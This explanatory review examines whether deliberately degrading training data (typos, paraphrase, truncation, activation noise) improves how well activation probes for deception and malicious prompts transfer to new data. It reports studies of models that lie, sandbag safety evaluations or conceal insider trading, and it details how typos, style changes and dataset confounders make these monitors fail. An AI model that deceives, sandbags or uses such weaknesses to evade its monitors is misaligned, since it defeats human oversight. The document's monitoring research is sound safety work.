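# Whether deliberately degraded training data makes activation probes generalize better

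## What probes, transfer and degraded training data are

An activation probe is a small classifier that takes the numbers a language model computes while it processes text and turns them into a score for some property, such as whether the model is lying or whether a user wants help with a cyberattack. Probes appeal to developers because they require little extra computation. The model has to compute those numbers anyway, as Kramár, Engels and colleagues point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), so the only added computation is the probe's own.

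A probe can fail on text that differs from its training data. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a deception probe on about 200 short statements of fact. Following a method from the research organisation Apollo Research, they gave Google's Gemma 2 9B each statement under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive, and trained the probe to tell which instruction the model had been given. They then tested the probe on ten datasets in which the model wrote its own replies in richer situations, some of which included pressure to lie. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe averaged 0.689, and on one dataset it scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing. When they trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, it scored 0.993 or more on nine of the ten, so the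 model's activations contained information that the first probe had missed.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions*, had GPT-4 check 500 inputs from real chatbot users, and more than 40% contained typing errors, grammatical mistakes or unrelated content. That suggests a simple remedy for probes, which is to degrade their training examples on purpose by misspelling, rewording or shortening the text, or by adding noise directly to the activations. A probe trained this way might learn to rely on more robust features. This needs to be tested, and the experiments so far use "generalization" to mean several different things.

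### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer computes a new list of numbers, called an activation, for every token, based on that token and the ones before it. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used in much of the research on probes, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each activation, so a 100-token message produces 3,200 activations.

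A probe needs only a few of these activations. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses one per message, from the last layer at the last token of the user's text. A probe's readout position is the token or tokens whose activations it takes as input.

Who wrote the text also matters. Text is on-policy if the monitored model wrote it and off-policy otherwise. The blue-whale statements were off-policy, since the experimenters wrote them and presented them as the model's words, while the replies in the ten test datasets were on-policy. The test replies therefore differed from the blue-whale statements in both author and subject.

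### The linear probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the linear probe as a tool for studying image networks, and compared it to a thermometer: it takes a reading at one layer and leaves the model as it was. For an activation x with d entries, the probe has one weight per entry and a constant b:

score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

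The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−score)), squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and one can read p as the probability that the example is positive (a lie, in the running case). Logistic regression then chooses w and b to make the average of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

as small as possible over the training examples, where y is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. This quantity is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and grows without limit when it is confident and wrong. Most researchers add a penalty on large weights. There are no local minima for the fitting to get stuck in, which means that the training data, much more than any luck in the fitting, settle what a linear probe ends up measuring.

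Geometrically, w is a direction, and the score measures how far the activation lies along it. If a typo moves an activation from x to x + δ, the score changes by w·δ. This change is zero when δ is at right angles to w, but even a small typo can push a lie's score below the threshold when δ points in the opposite direction to w. Training on altered copies with unchanged labels favours a w for which w·δ is small, which is the mechanism by which degradation could help a linear probe.

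There is some reason to think that degrading training data could help probes generalize. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that the directions a deception probe weights heavily appear to encode surface features of its training set, while the directions that transfer encode the same contrast more abstractly. Damaging those surface features might therefore shift the weight to other directions. But the degradation has to obscure any confounder, meaning a property that goes with the label in the training data but may not elsewhere. Otherwise, the probe can still use it. For example, adding typos to both honest and deceptive examples doesn't hide an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive person. A high score on the training distribution doesn't reveal this problem either. Belinkov stresses in *Probing Classifiers* (2021) that good probe performance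 establishes a correlation between activations and a property, but leaves open whether the model uses that property.

So far the probe has had one activation to work with. When it reads several, it has to combine them, and this is pooling. Take a reply of three tokens for which w·x comes to 2, −1 and 5, and let b be −3. Mean pooling averages the three values to get 2, so the score is −1 and p is 0.27. Maximum pooling keeps only the 5, for a score of 2 and a p of 0.88. Attention pooling learns how much each token should count; if it gives the three tokens weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is 1.1 and p is 0.75. With a cut-off at 0.5 the same reply passes as honest under the mean and counts as a lie under the other two. (Dilution of this kind is why Google's researchers tried attention and maximum pooling in probes for Gemini, where one harmful request may sit inside an enormous prompt.)

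### Measuring how well a probe does

The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. If two lies score 0.9 and 0.4 and two honest replies score 0.6 and 0.1, the lie scores higher in three of the four possible pairings of a lie with an honest reply, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. A value below 0.5, like the 0.374 above, means that positive examples score below negative ones more often than above them.

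AUROC needs no threshold, which is convenient for researchers but can mislead anyone who has to run a monitor. Harmless messages vastly outnumber harmful ones, so a usable threshold must produce very few false alarms, but AUROC averages over many thresholds that nobody would choose. Carlini, Chien and colleagues made this argument in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) about detectors that guess whether an example was in a model's training data, and they favored measuring the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. A common metric for probes is the detection rate at 1% false alarms, which is the share of positives caught when the threshold is set so that 1% of negatives trigger it.

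A small drop in AUROC can accompany a much larger drop in the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) added about three ordinary typing errors to each message and ran a probe for malicious prompts on the result. AUROC fell from 0.998 to 0.993, while the detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, so the share of malicious prompts the probe missed rose from 2.6% to 14.6%.

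Then there is the question of what to test on. An in-distribution test holds back some examples from the same datasets that supplied the training examples. Transfer is performance on data of a different kind. One demanding way to measure it is the leave-one-dataset-out test: given datasets D₁ to D_K, train on all of them except Dᵢ, test on Dᵢ, and repeat for every i. Fomin did this with a collection of 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts. Ordinary cross-validation, which splits each dataset between training and testing, gave an AUROC of 0.996 on Llama-3.1-8B. Holding out whole datasets gave 0.912, and across four models the gap ran from 8.0 to 16.5 points. In cross-validation a probe can profit from recognising which dataset a message comes from, and this shortcut is easiest where a dataset is entirely malicious or entirely harmless, as many of these were. Such datasets do not account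 for the gap, though: on five datasets that mixed the two classes, Fomin still found a weighted gap of 12.5 points. (A dataset with only one class has no pairs to rank, which is why Fomin pools the scores from all the rounds before computing AUROC.)

### Kinds of degradation, and when the label stops being true

Degradation deliberately removes or corrupts information in the training inputs or activations in a way that is meant to keep the label correct. Augmentation is a broader term for adding altered copies of training examples, whether or not the copies lose or corrupt information. For example, adding a polished rewrite of a clumsy sentence is augmentation but not degradation.

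Training data can be degraded before or after the model runs. Character errors and paraphrases change the text beforehand, so the model must process every altered copy, but the resulting activations are ones that real text can produce. Random noise is added to the activations afterwards. This takes far less compute, because one stored activation can yield any number of noisy copies, but there may be no text that would produce those noisy activations. Truncation can happen at either stage. In a model where each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, deleting the end of a text and discarding the activations of its last tokens give the probe the same input.

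They also differ in how the label becomes wrong. With noise, the probe trains on x + ε, where every entry of ε is a random number of typical size s. This randomly changes the score by about s times the length of w. The label still fits as long as that change is small compared with the gap between the scores of lies and honest replies. When the change is larger, noisy lies score like honest replies, and the training set contains labels for information that is no longer in the activations.

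Character errors include neighbouring-key slips, missing spaces, stray capitals and wrong punctuation, and Wang and colleagues also include errors typical of speech recognition and scanned text. Most of these don't change the meaning, but a slip that turns 1969 into 1968 can make a true statement false. David and colleagues call an edit intent-preserving if a human reader would think both versions express the same intent. To check this, they used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to compare responses to clean and misspelled prompts. It classified the intent as preserved in 94.6% of 594 pairs, but the responses as equivalent in only 76.6%. Adding typos would therefore leave labels for the user's intent mostly valid, but labels for the model's response would need to be rechecked.

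Paraphrasing and changing style are riskier because a rewrite can soften a request until it is no longer harmful. Kramár and colleagues faced this problem when they built a test set by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro to work each cyberattack request into a story, so they used an automatic rater to confirm that the model's response was actually harmful. For deception probes, having another model reword a lie also turns on-policy text into off-policy text, so the training data change in two ways at once.

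What can be removed from training data depends on the label, as truncation shows most clearly. Natarajan and colleagues left the last five tokens of each statement out of training, so the probe was trained on the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not on those for "largest" or "smallest". They did this to stop the probe from picking up on whether the fact was true. The label recorded which instruction the model had received, so it still applied to the shortened statements. If it had recorded whether the statement was false, the same truncation would have removed the evidence for it.

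### Three steps of generalization

When a researcher reports that degraded training data made a probe more robust, the claim may sit at any of three levels.

| Step | What differs between training and test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: same degradation, same datasets | Train on typos, test on typos |
| 2 | The degradation: an unseen one of the same sort | Train on some writing styles, test on others |
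| 3 | The data: a new dataset or a new kind of deception | Train on misspelled facts, test on conversations in which the model lies under pressure |

At each step, the fair comparison is with a matched control, which is a probe trained with the same recipe and the same number of examples but without the degradation. The number of examples has to match because augmentation usually enlarges the training set, and a larger training set can help on its own.

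Step one is the easiest to reach. When David and colleagues retrained their probe on random mixtures of typing errors, its detection rate on misspelled prompts rose from 85.4% back up to 93.8%, with no loss on clean ones. Step two does not follow automatically. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018) found that image networks trained on one distortion beat human observers on that distortion but generally got no better at others. Deception probes have generalized better, at least across styles. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found that probes with an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data collapsed when the style changed. Training on restyled examples raised their average AUROC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983.

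The monitor of real conversations needs step three, which is a much bigger jump. Typos lowered detection by 12 points for the probe of David and colleagues. On clean text from datasets left out of training, the same kind of probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts at a 1% false alarm rate, measured on the seven datasets that contained both classes. Using a more powerful detector does not solve the problem. When Anthropic fine-tuned whole language models to say whether they had lied, the AUROC was 0.95 on familiar kinds of lie and roughly 0.70 to 0.75 on kinds left out of training. An older result from machine translation hints at how degradation might fare here. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) found that artificial typos in training recovered 20% to 50% of the quality lost to natural typos, but had no significant effect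 on a separate dataset of noisy text.

Researchers testing probes on new kinds of deception also have to decide what counts as a positive example. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model consistently says as its ordinary assistant self. By this definition, a model playing a conspiracy theorist is lying when it asserts that the Moon landing was filmed in a studio. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag such statements. Someone who regards role-play as honest performance would score those probes as correct, and would count flagging the statements as an error.

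## Finding out why a probe fails on new data

When a probe's AUROC drops on new data, whether degraded training data could help depends on the cause. There are four main possible causes. The probe may be detecting a confounder. A surface change such as a typo may move the activation at the readout position. Harmless tokens may dilute the signal in a long input. Or the model may encode the new case weakly or differently from the training cases. Several of these can affect one probe at once, so it makes sense to test for all of them.

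| Cause | Test | What degraded training data could do |
|---|---|---|
| The probe reads a confounder | Build examples in which the suspected confounder and the label disagree | Help, if the degradation hides the confounder |
| A surface change moves the activation at the readout position | Edit examples the probe gets right, keep the meaning, and score them again; then read at another token | Help against similar edits |
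| Harmless tokens dilute the signal | Pad a short example with harmless text and compare single-token scores with the pooled score | Little; the probe needs long examples or different pooling |
| The model encodes the new case differently or weakly | Train a new probe on labelled examples of the new case, at the same layer and token | Nothing, if the signal is missing there; little, if it lies along a direction absent from the training data |

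The editing and padding tests need no new labels, because each changed example keeps the label of the original. Training a new probe requires labelled examples from the new data. Confounders are the hardest to test for, because someone first has to guess what they might be.

### How far deception probes fall

Much of the work on transfer starts from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), which trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with two simple datasets. One contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other consisted of responses to short roleplaying scenarios. The paper then tested the probes on more realistic deception, in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1% of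 ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

The detection rate has not replicated as well as the AUROC. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, could reproduce it only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the scores of a response's tokens and then sets the threshold on those averages, but the code set it on the scores of individual tokens. When they corrected this, the detection rate on the roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%. The correction does not affect AUROC, so the threshold is worth checking before any deeper cause.

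A 2026 replication found a much larger problem on smaller models. It exactly reproduced nine of the published AUROC values from the released scores, then tested five open models with 1 billion to 9 billion parameters. For each model, it trained one probe on roleplaying, one on insider trading and one on sandbagging, and tested each on the other two datasets. The average AUROC within a dataset was 0.88 to 0.91, depending on the model, but the average over the 30 cross-dataset tests was 0.468.

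The roleplaying probes ranked sandbagging responses backwards on all five models, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. Scores this far below chance mean that the activations do separate the two classes, but the probe ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the scores would give AUROCs of roughly 0.73 to 0.84, but labelled sandbagging examples would be needed to know that they should be reversed. The roleplaying responses are free-form dialogue and the sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers, so formatting may be a confounder. Probes trained and tested on sandbagging scored 0.99 or more even on the 1-billion-parameter model, which also suggests that an easy cue is available, though the replication did not establish what it was.

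Its results also depend on the set-up. All the responses came from the 70B model, so they were off-policy for the small models, and the probes used a layer a little over a quarter of the way through each model. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports an AUROC of 0.606 for the same transfer, from roleplaying to sandbagging, on one of the same models, Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.157 in the replication. That experiment used a layer near the middle of the model, which earlier work had found best for transfer, and its preprocessing also differed. A researcher who gets an AUROC as low as 0.157 should try other layers before blaming the training data.

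### Checking whether the signal is there

The most informative test is to train a new probe on the data where the old one failed. If the new probe also fails, there may be no usable signal at that layer and token. If it succeeds, the old probe used the wrong direction.

In the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B, the probe trained on roleplaying scored 0.706 and 0.874 on two insider-trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those three datasets scored 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869, even though they could use only the 100 directions along which the roleplaying activations varied most (their top principal components). Those directions therefore contained most of the information needed to classify the three datasets.

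This leaves open whether one direction can work on both the old data and the new. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection* tests this with a search that adds principal components one at a time, keeping whichever most improves AUROC on the new dataset. The probe's weights still come from the roleplaying data alone. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.929 on the harder insider-trading dataset with about 15 components, and 0.832 on sandbagging with about 14. Because the search uses labels from the new dataset to choose components, its results are an upper bound on transfer, and it can't replace a method that works without those labels. But the results show that the roleplaying data supported a direction that transfers, and that ordinary training did not find it. Degraded training data can help most in this situation.

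A high score from the new probe can mislead, because the new dataset may have its own confounders. One control is a classifier trained only on the text. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods based on short sequences of words detected malicious inputs about as well as probes did, and traced the probes' success to trigger words and patterns of instruction. If a word-counting classifier does as well as the new probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness or deception.

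The other difficulty is finding enough labelled examples, since real cases of deception may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with one to ten positive examples. On a benchmark of honesty under pressure, using 340 negative examples instead of matching the number of positives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.055 on average. With 50 to 150 positives, the benefit was only 0.007. So the test is possible with very few positives if there are plenty of honest examples. A low score from a probe trained on five lies would still be hard to interpret, because five may be too few.

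### Confounders between datasets

Fomin's experiments on malicious prompts are the most thorough test of whether a confounder explains poor transfer. The table compares his results from ordinary cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out tests on four models.

| Model | Cross-validation AUROC | Leave-one-dataset-out AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
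| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

These averages hide large differences between datasets. On jayavibhav, where half the examples are malicious, the Llama probe was 94.5% accurate when it was trained on other examples from the same dataset and 69.1% accurate when it was not. On SafeGuard, the figures were 97.9% and 96.7%. Differences between models are also hard to predict. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where the malicious instruction is in the output of a software tool, while the Qwen-3.5-2B probe caught none.

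Fomin then trained a classifier on the same activations as the probe to identify which of 17 datasets a prompt came from, and it was right 89.1% of the time. The activations therefore contain enough information for a probe to use dataset identity as a shortcut. He found the 16 directions that best identified the dataset and removed them from the activations before training the probe. Accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, though it should have risen if those directions had held only a shortcut. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points. The changes on individual datasets were much larger, with accuracy rising by 21.4 points on a set of malicious emails and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent.

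Fomin's explanation is that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify malicious prompts, though he does not claim that shortcuts cause the whole gap. Seven standard remedies, including reweighting the datasets and training against a dataset classifier, changed accuracy by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. These results are discouraging for untargeted degradation, because typos would leave an email recognizable as an email, and an alteration strong enough to hide a prompt's source might also hide some of what makes it malicious.

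A more direct test breaks the link between the confounder and the label. von Klinski and colleagues did this for lie detectors by giving true and false statements the same persona, so that the system prompt did not indicate which statements were true. On Gemma 4, one probe passed three other confounder tests almost perfectly but scored 0.171 on this one, so passing several such tests doesn't guarantee that a probe is free of confounders.

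### Surface changes at the readout position

Researchers can test for this cause by editing examples that the probe classifies correctly, without changing their meaning, and measuring how far the score moves. It helps to make the same edit in several places, because if a typo matters only near the token that the probe reads, the problem lies in the readout position. In the typo experiments of David and colleagues, for example, several of the edits changed the last word or the closing punctuation. Degraded training data is well suited to this problem.

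Rewording the questions is a harder version of the same test. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) describes an honesty direction, fitted to questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark, that separated the classes almost perfectly on the original wording. On 106 paraphrased questions, the AUROC was between 0.52 and 0.59 across five models, even when the paraphrase only replaced words with synonyms. The direction was not refitted to the paraphrases, so a second probe trained on them would be needed to tell whether the first depended on the original wording or the signal had disappeared.

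Another option is to keep the text unchanged and apply the probe at a different token. When Fomin moved the readout from the last token of the user's message to the last token of the whole prompt, accuracy rose from 43% to 65% on a set of harmful requests but fell from 71% to 29% on the malicious emails.

David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, used a more controlled method. They added a short instruction after the user's message and read the activation at the end of it, so that the probe always read the same words. They then varied the instruction and tested on datasets left out of training. The changes in AUROC, in percentage points, were:

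| Text added after the message | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.14 | +1.29 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.44 | +0.61 |
| A request to classify it as A or B | +3.61 | +2.71 |
| A request to classify it as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +3.23 |

On Llama, the unrelated fact didn't help at all, though it should have helped as much as the other instructions if an unstable readout position were the whole problem. Asking the model to classify the message did help, even with the meaningless labels A and B, so the benefit seems to come from what the instruction makes the model compute. In a separate analysis of Gemma, David and Fomin found that the instruction aligned the directions for different sources of malicious prompts, and that AUROC on a left-out source rose from 0.74 to 0.93. Llama already scored 0.93 on that measure without any instruction.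 The training prompts stayed the same throughout, so some failures that look like a shortage of good training data may be fixable without changing the training prompts.

### Dilution in long inputs

Dilution follows from the arithmetic of mean pooling. Suppose that k of an input's n tokens each have a score of a, and that the rest have a score of c. The pooled score is then

c + (k/n)(a − c)

If ten suspicious tokens score 5 and the rest score −1, the pooled score is 2 for a 20-token input but −0.94 for a 1,000-token input, close to the −1 of a completely harmless input.

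Padding a short example with harmless text shows whether a probe fails on long inputs because averaging dilutes the scores of the suspicious tokens. If those tokens keep their high scores while the pooled score falls, the cause is dilution, and a different pooling method may fix it. If their own scores fall too, the added text has changed how the model processes them, and changing the pooling method won't be enough. Adding typos or paraphrases to the training data doesn't affect the averaging. Shortening the training examples could make the probe worse, because they would be even less like the long inputs on which it fails.

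### When the model encodes the new case differently

Sometimes a probe fails because the direction that represents the property changes. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that a model can represent information as factual at the start of a conversation and as non-factual by the end, or the reverse. This happened mainly to information relevant to the conversation, while generic facts were mostly stable. A truth probe fitted to isolated statements would then give reversed answers late in such a conversation. Training it on examples from late in conversations might prevent this, but misspelling the isolated statements would not.

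Cooney and colleagues studied a different change, from models that lie because of an instruction to models that lie because of their training. They fine-tuned 13 "model organisms", which are models deliberately given a bad behaviour for study. One kind assumes that the user is female and translates into French accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. To make sure that these denials were lies, the researchers kept only training examples in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They also checked that the belief affected answers to new kinds of question. Otherwise, a model might have learned to produce a false sentence without believing the opposite, and a probe that didn't flag the sentence would be correct. The researchers found limited evidence that the models in seven earlier families of model organisms held the beliefs they were supposed to be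 lying about.

They tested two activation probes. One used the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues and was trained on statements of fact made under honest and deceptive instructions. The other, called Did-You-Lie, reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer when it is asked afterwards whether it lied. The table gives the median results. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged, so guessing gives 0.5.

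| Probe | Measure | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill recipe | Balanced accuracy | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Goldowsky-Dill recipe | AUROC | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Did-You-Lie | AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |

The researchers trained new probes for every model organism, so reusing the original model's probes cannot explain the drop. Part of the drop comes from the threshold. A probe with an AUROC of 0.75 still tends to rank lies above honest answers, even if its balanced accuracy is close to chance.

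Trained lies differ from the prompted ones in both the behaviour and its source. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues used a system prompt to make an ordinary model keep the same secret about the user's gender. The probe built on the Goldowsky-Dill recipe had an AUROC of only 0.68, so it did badly on this kind of lie whether or not the model had been fine-tuned. Did-You-Lie scored between 0.90 and 0.93, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its drop on the trained lies.

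The two probes therefore need different remedies. The first might benefit from training examples in which a model hides something it knows, and the second from examples produced by models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues suggest training detectors on a varied set of model organisms. Adding noise or typos to the original statements of fact would not supply either kind of example.

### A weak probe or a fading representation

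In the cases so far, a better probe could usually have found the signal. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* that the signal itself can fade. They studied how well probes separate true statements from false ones as the text becomes less like the model's training data.

The researchers altered four sets of statements and question-answer pairs. They made one to five random character errors, inserted a stray punctuation mark every 25, 20, 15, 10 or 5 characters, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated them into French and Spanish. They also negated statements, which reverses their truth value, so the labels had to change too.

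To measure how unfamiliar the altered text was, they used perplexity. For a text of N tokens this is

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁))

where P is the probability the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, Haller and colleagues checked this measure against the number of times six-token sequences from the statements appeared in that data. The correlation was −0.69, so text with rarer sequences did tend to have higher perplexity.

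For each model, they then fitted a straight line to AUROC against average perplexity. A more negative slope means AUROC fell faster as the text became less familiar to the model. True-False is a set of simple factual statements, and MMLU is a broad exam-style benchmark.

| Model | True-False, linear probe | True-False, non-linear probe | MMLU, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | −0.98 | −1.53 | −3.35 |
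| OLMo-7B Instruct | −0.84 | −1.37 | −0.66 |
| OLMo-7B Base | −0.79 | −1.45 | −0.23 |
| OLMo-2-13B | −0.69 | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| OLMo-2-7B | −0.69 | −0.68 | −1.39 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.49 | −0.45 | −1.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.47 | −0.71 | −0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.46 | −0.43 | −1.89 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.00 | −0.07 | 0.00 |

The largest model's AUROC fell fastest, and the Gemma models' AUROC appears to have hardly fallen. Both results are hard to interpret, partly because perplexity depends on the model, which makes the slopes only roughly comparable. The zeros for Gemma's linear probes also have a reported error of zero, which is suspicious because a working probe's AUROC would vary slightly from one altered dataset to the next. A probe that always gave the same score would also produce these zeros. Llama-3.2-1B's AUROC had little room to fall, since it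 was only 0.59 on the unaltered True-False statements.

Haller and colleagues trained their probes on the altered text as well as testing them on it. This rules out the simplest explanation for the failure, which is that a probe trained on clean text did not recognise the altered version. Earlier researchers had found that truth probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones, but probes trained on negated statements separated true from false as well as before, so the problem was a weak probe that better training data fixed. Retraining was not enough for typos, stray punctuation and unusual word order.

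Two further results support the idea that the representation fades. The researchers asked each model directly whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two answers. This method uses no trained probe, and its performance on Llama-3.1-8B degraded faster than either probe's, with a slope of −0.64. When the researchers kept only the MMLU questions the model had answered correctly in their original form, AUROC fell about as fast as on the full set.

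Still, these results show only that the signal became harder to find at the last token of one layer, which was chosen for its performance on unaltered text. A typo might change the layer at which the model computes whether a statement is true, or leave the evidence at an earlier token. Some alterations may also have removed the evidence itself, as a typo in a date can. Translation reduced AUROC sharply without raising perplexity much, so unfamiliarity, as measured by perplexity, cannot be the whole explanation.

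Training on degraded text did not fully fix the truth probes, which lost AUROC even when the training and test text had the same kind of typos. David and colleagues had more success with their malicious-prompt probe, recovering most of the lost detection by retraining it in this way. One possible reason is that malicious intent usually shows in many words of a prompt, while the truth of a statement can depend on a single name or number. To find out whether the truth signal has disappeared or only moved, one would have to train probes on the altered text at several tokens and layers, with increasing numbers of examples. If all their scores levelled off below the score on clean text, more degraded examples would be unlikely to help.

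## Adding random noise to the activations

The easiest way to degrade a probe's training data is to add random noise, ε, to the stored activations. For a linear probe, a short calculation explains most of the effect by showing that the noise acts as a penalty on the probe's weights. Whether this penalty improves transfer depends on how much noise is added in each direction and on how the confounder is oriented relative to the noise.

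### Noise as a penalty on the weights

Suppose the noise ε has mean zero and covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how large the noise is in each entry of the activation and how the noise in different entries is correlated. Adding ε to the activation x changes the probe's score from z = w·x + b to z + w·ε, which has mean z and variance wᵀΣw.

The logistic loss given earlier equals

log(1 + e^z) − yz

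Noise doesn't change the average of yz, because the upward and downward moves cancel. The other term curves upwards, so an upward move adds more to it than a downward move of the same size takes away, and noise raises its average. Its curvature is p(1 − p), where p is the probe's estimate that the example is positive. For small noise, a second-order Taylor expansion then gives

average loss with noise ≈ loss without noise + ½ p(1 − p) wᵀΣw

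Bishop (1995) derived the general version of this result for neural networks in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*. For the logistic loss, he had to drop some terms that vanish only near the best possible fit, but in a linear probe those terms cancel exactly.

Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) point out in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that the penalty does not depend on the label y. This limits how much noise can help with transfer, because the penalty cannot distinguish a confounder from a feature that really tracks deception. Any such knowledge has to come from whoever chooses Σ.

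The simplest choice is to add independent noise of variance s² to every entry. Then wᵀΣw is s² times the squared length of w, so the noise penalty is the ordinary L2 penalty that most probes already have, multiplied by p(1 − p). That factor is 0.25 when the probe gives both classes equal probability and about 0.01 when it gives one class 99%, so the penalty comes mostly from uncertain examples. In linear regression with squared error, the factor disappears and training with this noise is exactly equivalent to using an L2 penalty.

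The approximation gets worse as the probe becomes more confident, and Wager and colleagues found that it understates the penalty for very confident predictions. Probes often make such predictions on their training data, because a few hundred examples are usually easy to separate perfectly when each activation has thousands of entries. For a positive example with a score of 5 and noise that gives the score a standard deviation of 5, the formula gives a penalty of 0.08, but the exact average is 0.49. Real noise therefore constrains the weights more than the formula suggests.

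In *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks* (1995), Bishop recommended explicit regularization over training with noise for most practical purposes. This advice suits linear probes well, because a developer can get the effect of noise without sampling any. Raising the L2 penalty has the effect of adding equal noise in every direction, and adding a multiple of wᵀΣw to the loss has the effect of adding noise with covariance proportional to Σ.

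Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained linear probes to tell factual answers from hallucinated (made-up) ones. On instruction-tuned models, making the L2 penalty a thousand times stronger raised the average AUROC at the best layer from 0.935 to 0.957. Adding noise to the weakly regularized probe might have produced a similar gain. A fair test of activation noise therefore needs a matched control with a tuned L2 penalty.

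### When equal noise helps and when it hurts

A probe with two features is enough to show how noise can either make transfer work or make it fail. One feature tracks deception in both the training and test data. The other is a confounder, such as reply length, that correlates positively with deception in the training data and negatively in the test data.

Suppose that feature i averages +aᵢ in deceptive replies and −aᵢ in honest ones, that it varies normally with variance vᵢ within each class, and that the two features vary independently. Training adds noise of variance sᵢ. The best linear probe for the noisy data, known as the linear discriminant, then has the weights

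wᵢ = aᵢ / (vᵢ + sᵢ)

up to a common factor that doesn't affect AUROC. Logistic regression finds the same direction if it has enough data.

The test data have no added noise, but the confounder's sign is flipped. Subscript 1 refers to the true feature and subscript 2 to the confounder. Deceptive replies have an average score of m = w₁a₁ − w₂a₂, honest replies average −m, and the scores in each group have variance σ² = w₁²v₁ + w₂²v₂. The AUROC is Φ(√2 m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

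In case A, the true feature has a = 1 and v = 0.25, and the confounder has a = 3 and v = 9. Without noise, the weights are 1/0.25 = 4 and 3/9 = 1/3. At test, m is 4 − 1 = 3 and σ² is 4 + 1 = 5, so the AUROC is 0.97. In case B, the true feature has a = 2 and v = 1, and the confounder has a = 0.5 and v = 0.01.

| Case and noise variance | Weight on true feature | Weight on confounder | AUROC on data like the training data | AUROC with the confounder flipped |
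|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no noise | 4 | 0.33 | 0.999 | 0.97 |
| A, 4 on both features | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| A, 27 on the confounder only | 4 | 0.08 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| B, no noise | 2 | 50 | 1.000 | near 0 |
| B, 1 on both features | 1 | 0.50 | 0.999 | 0.99 |

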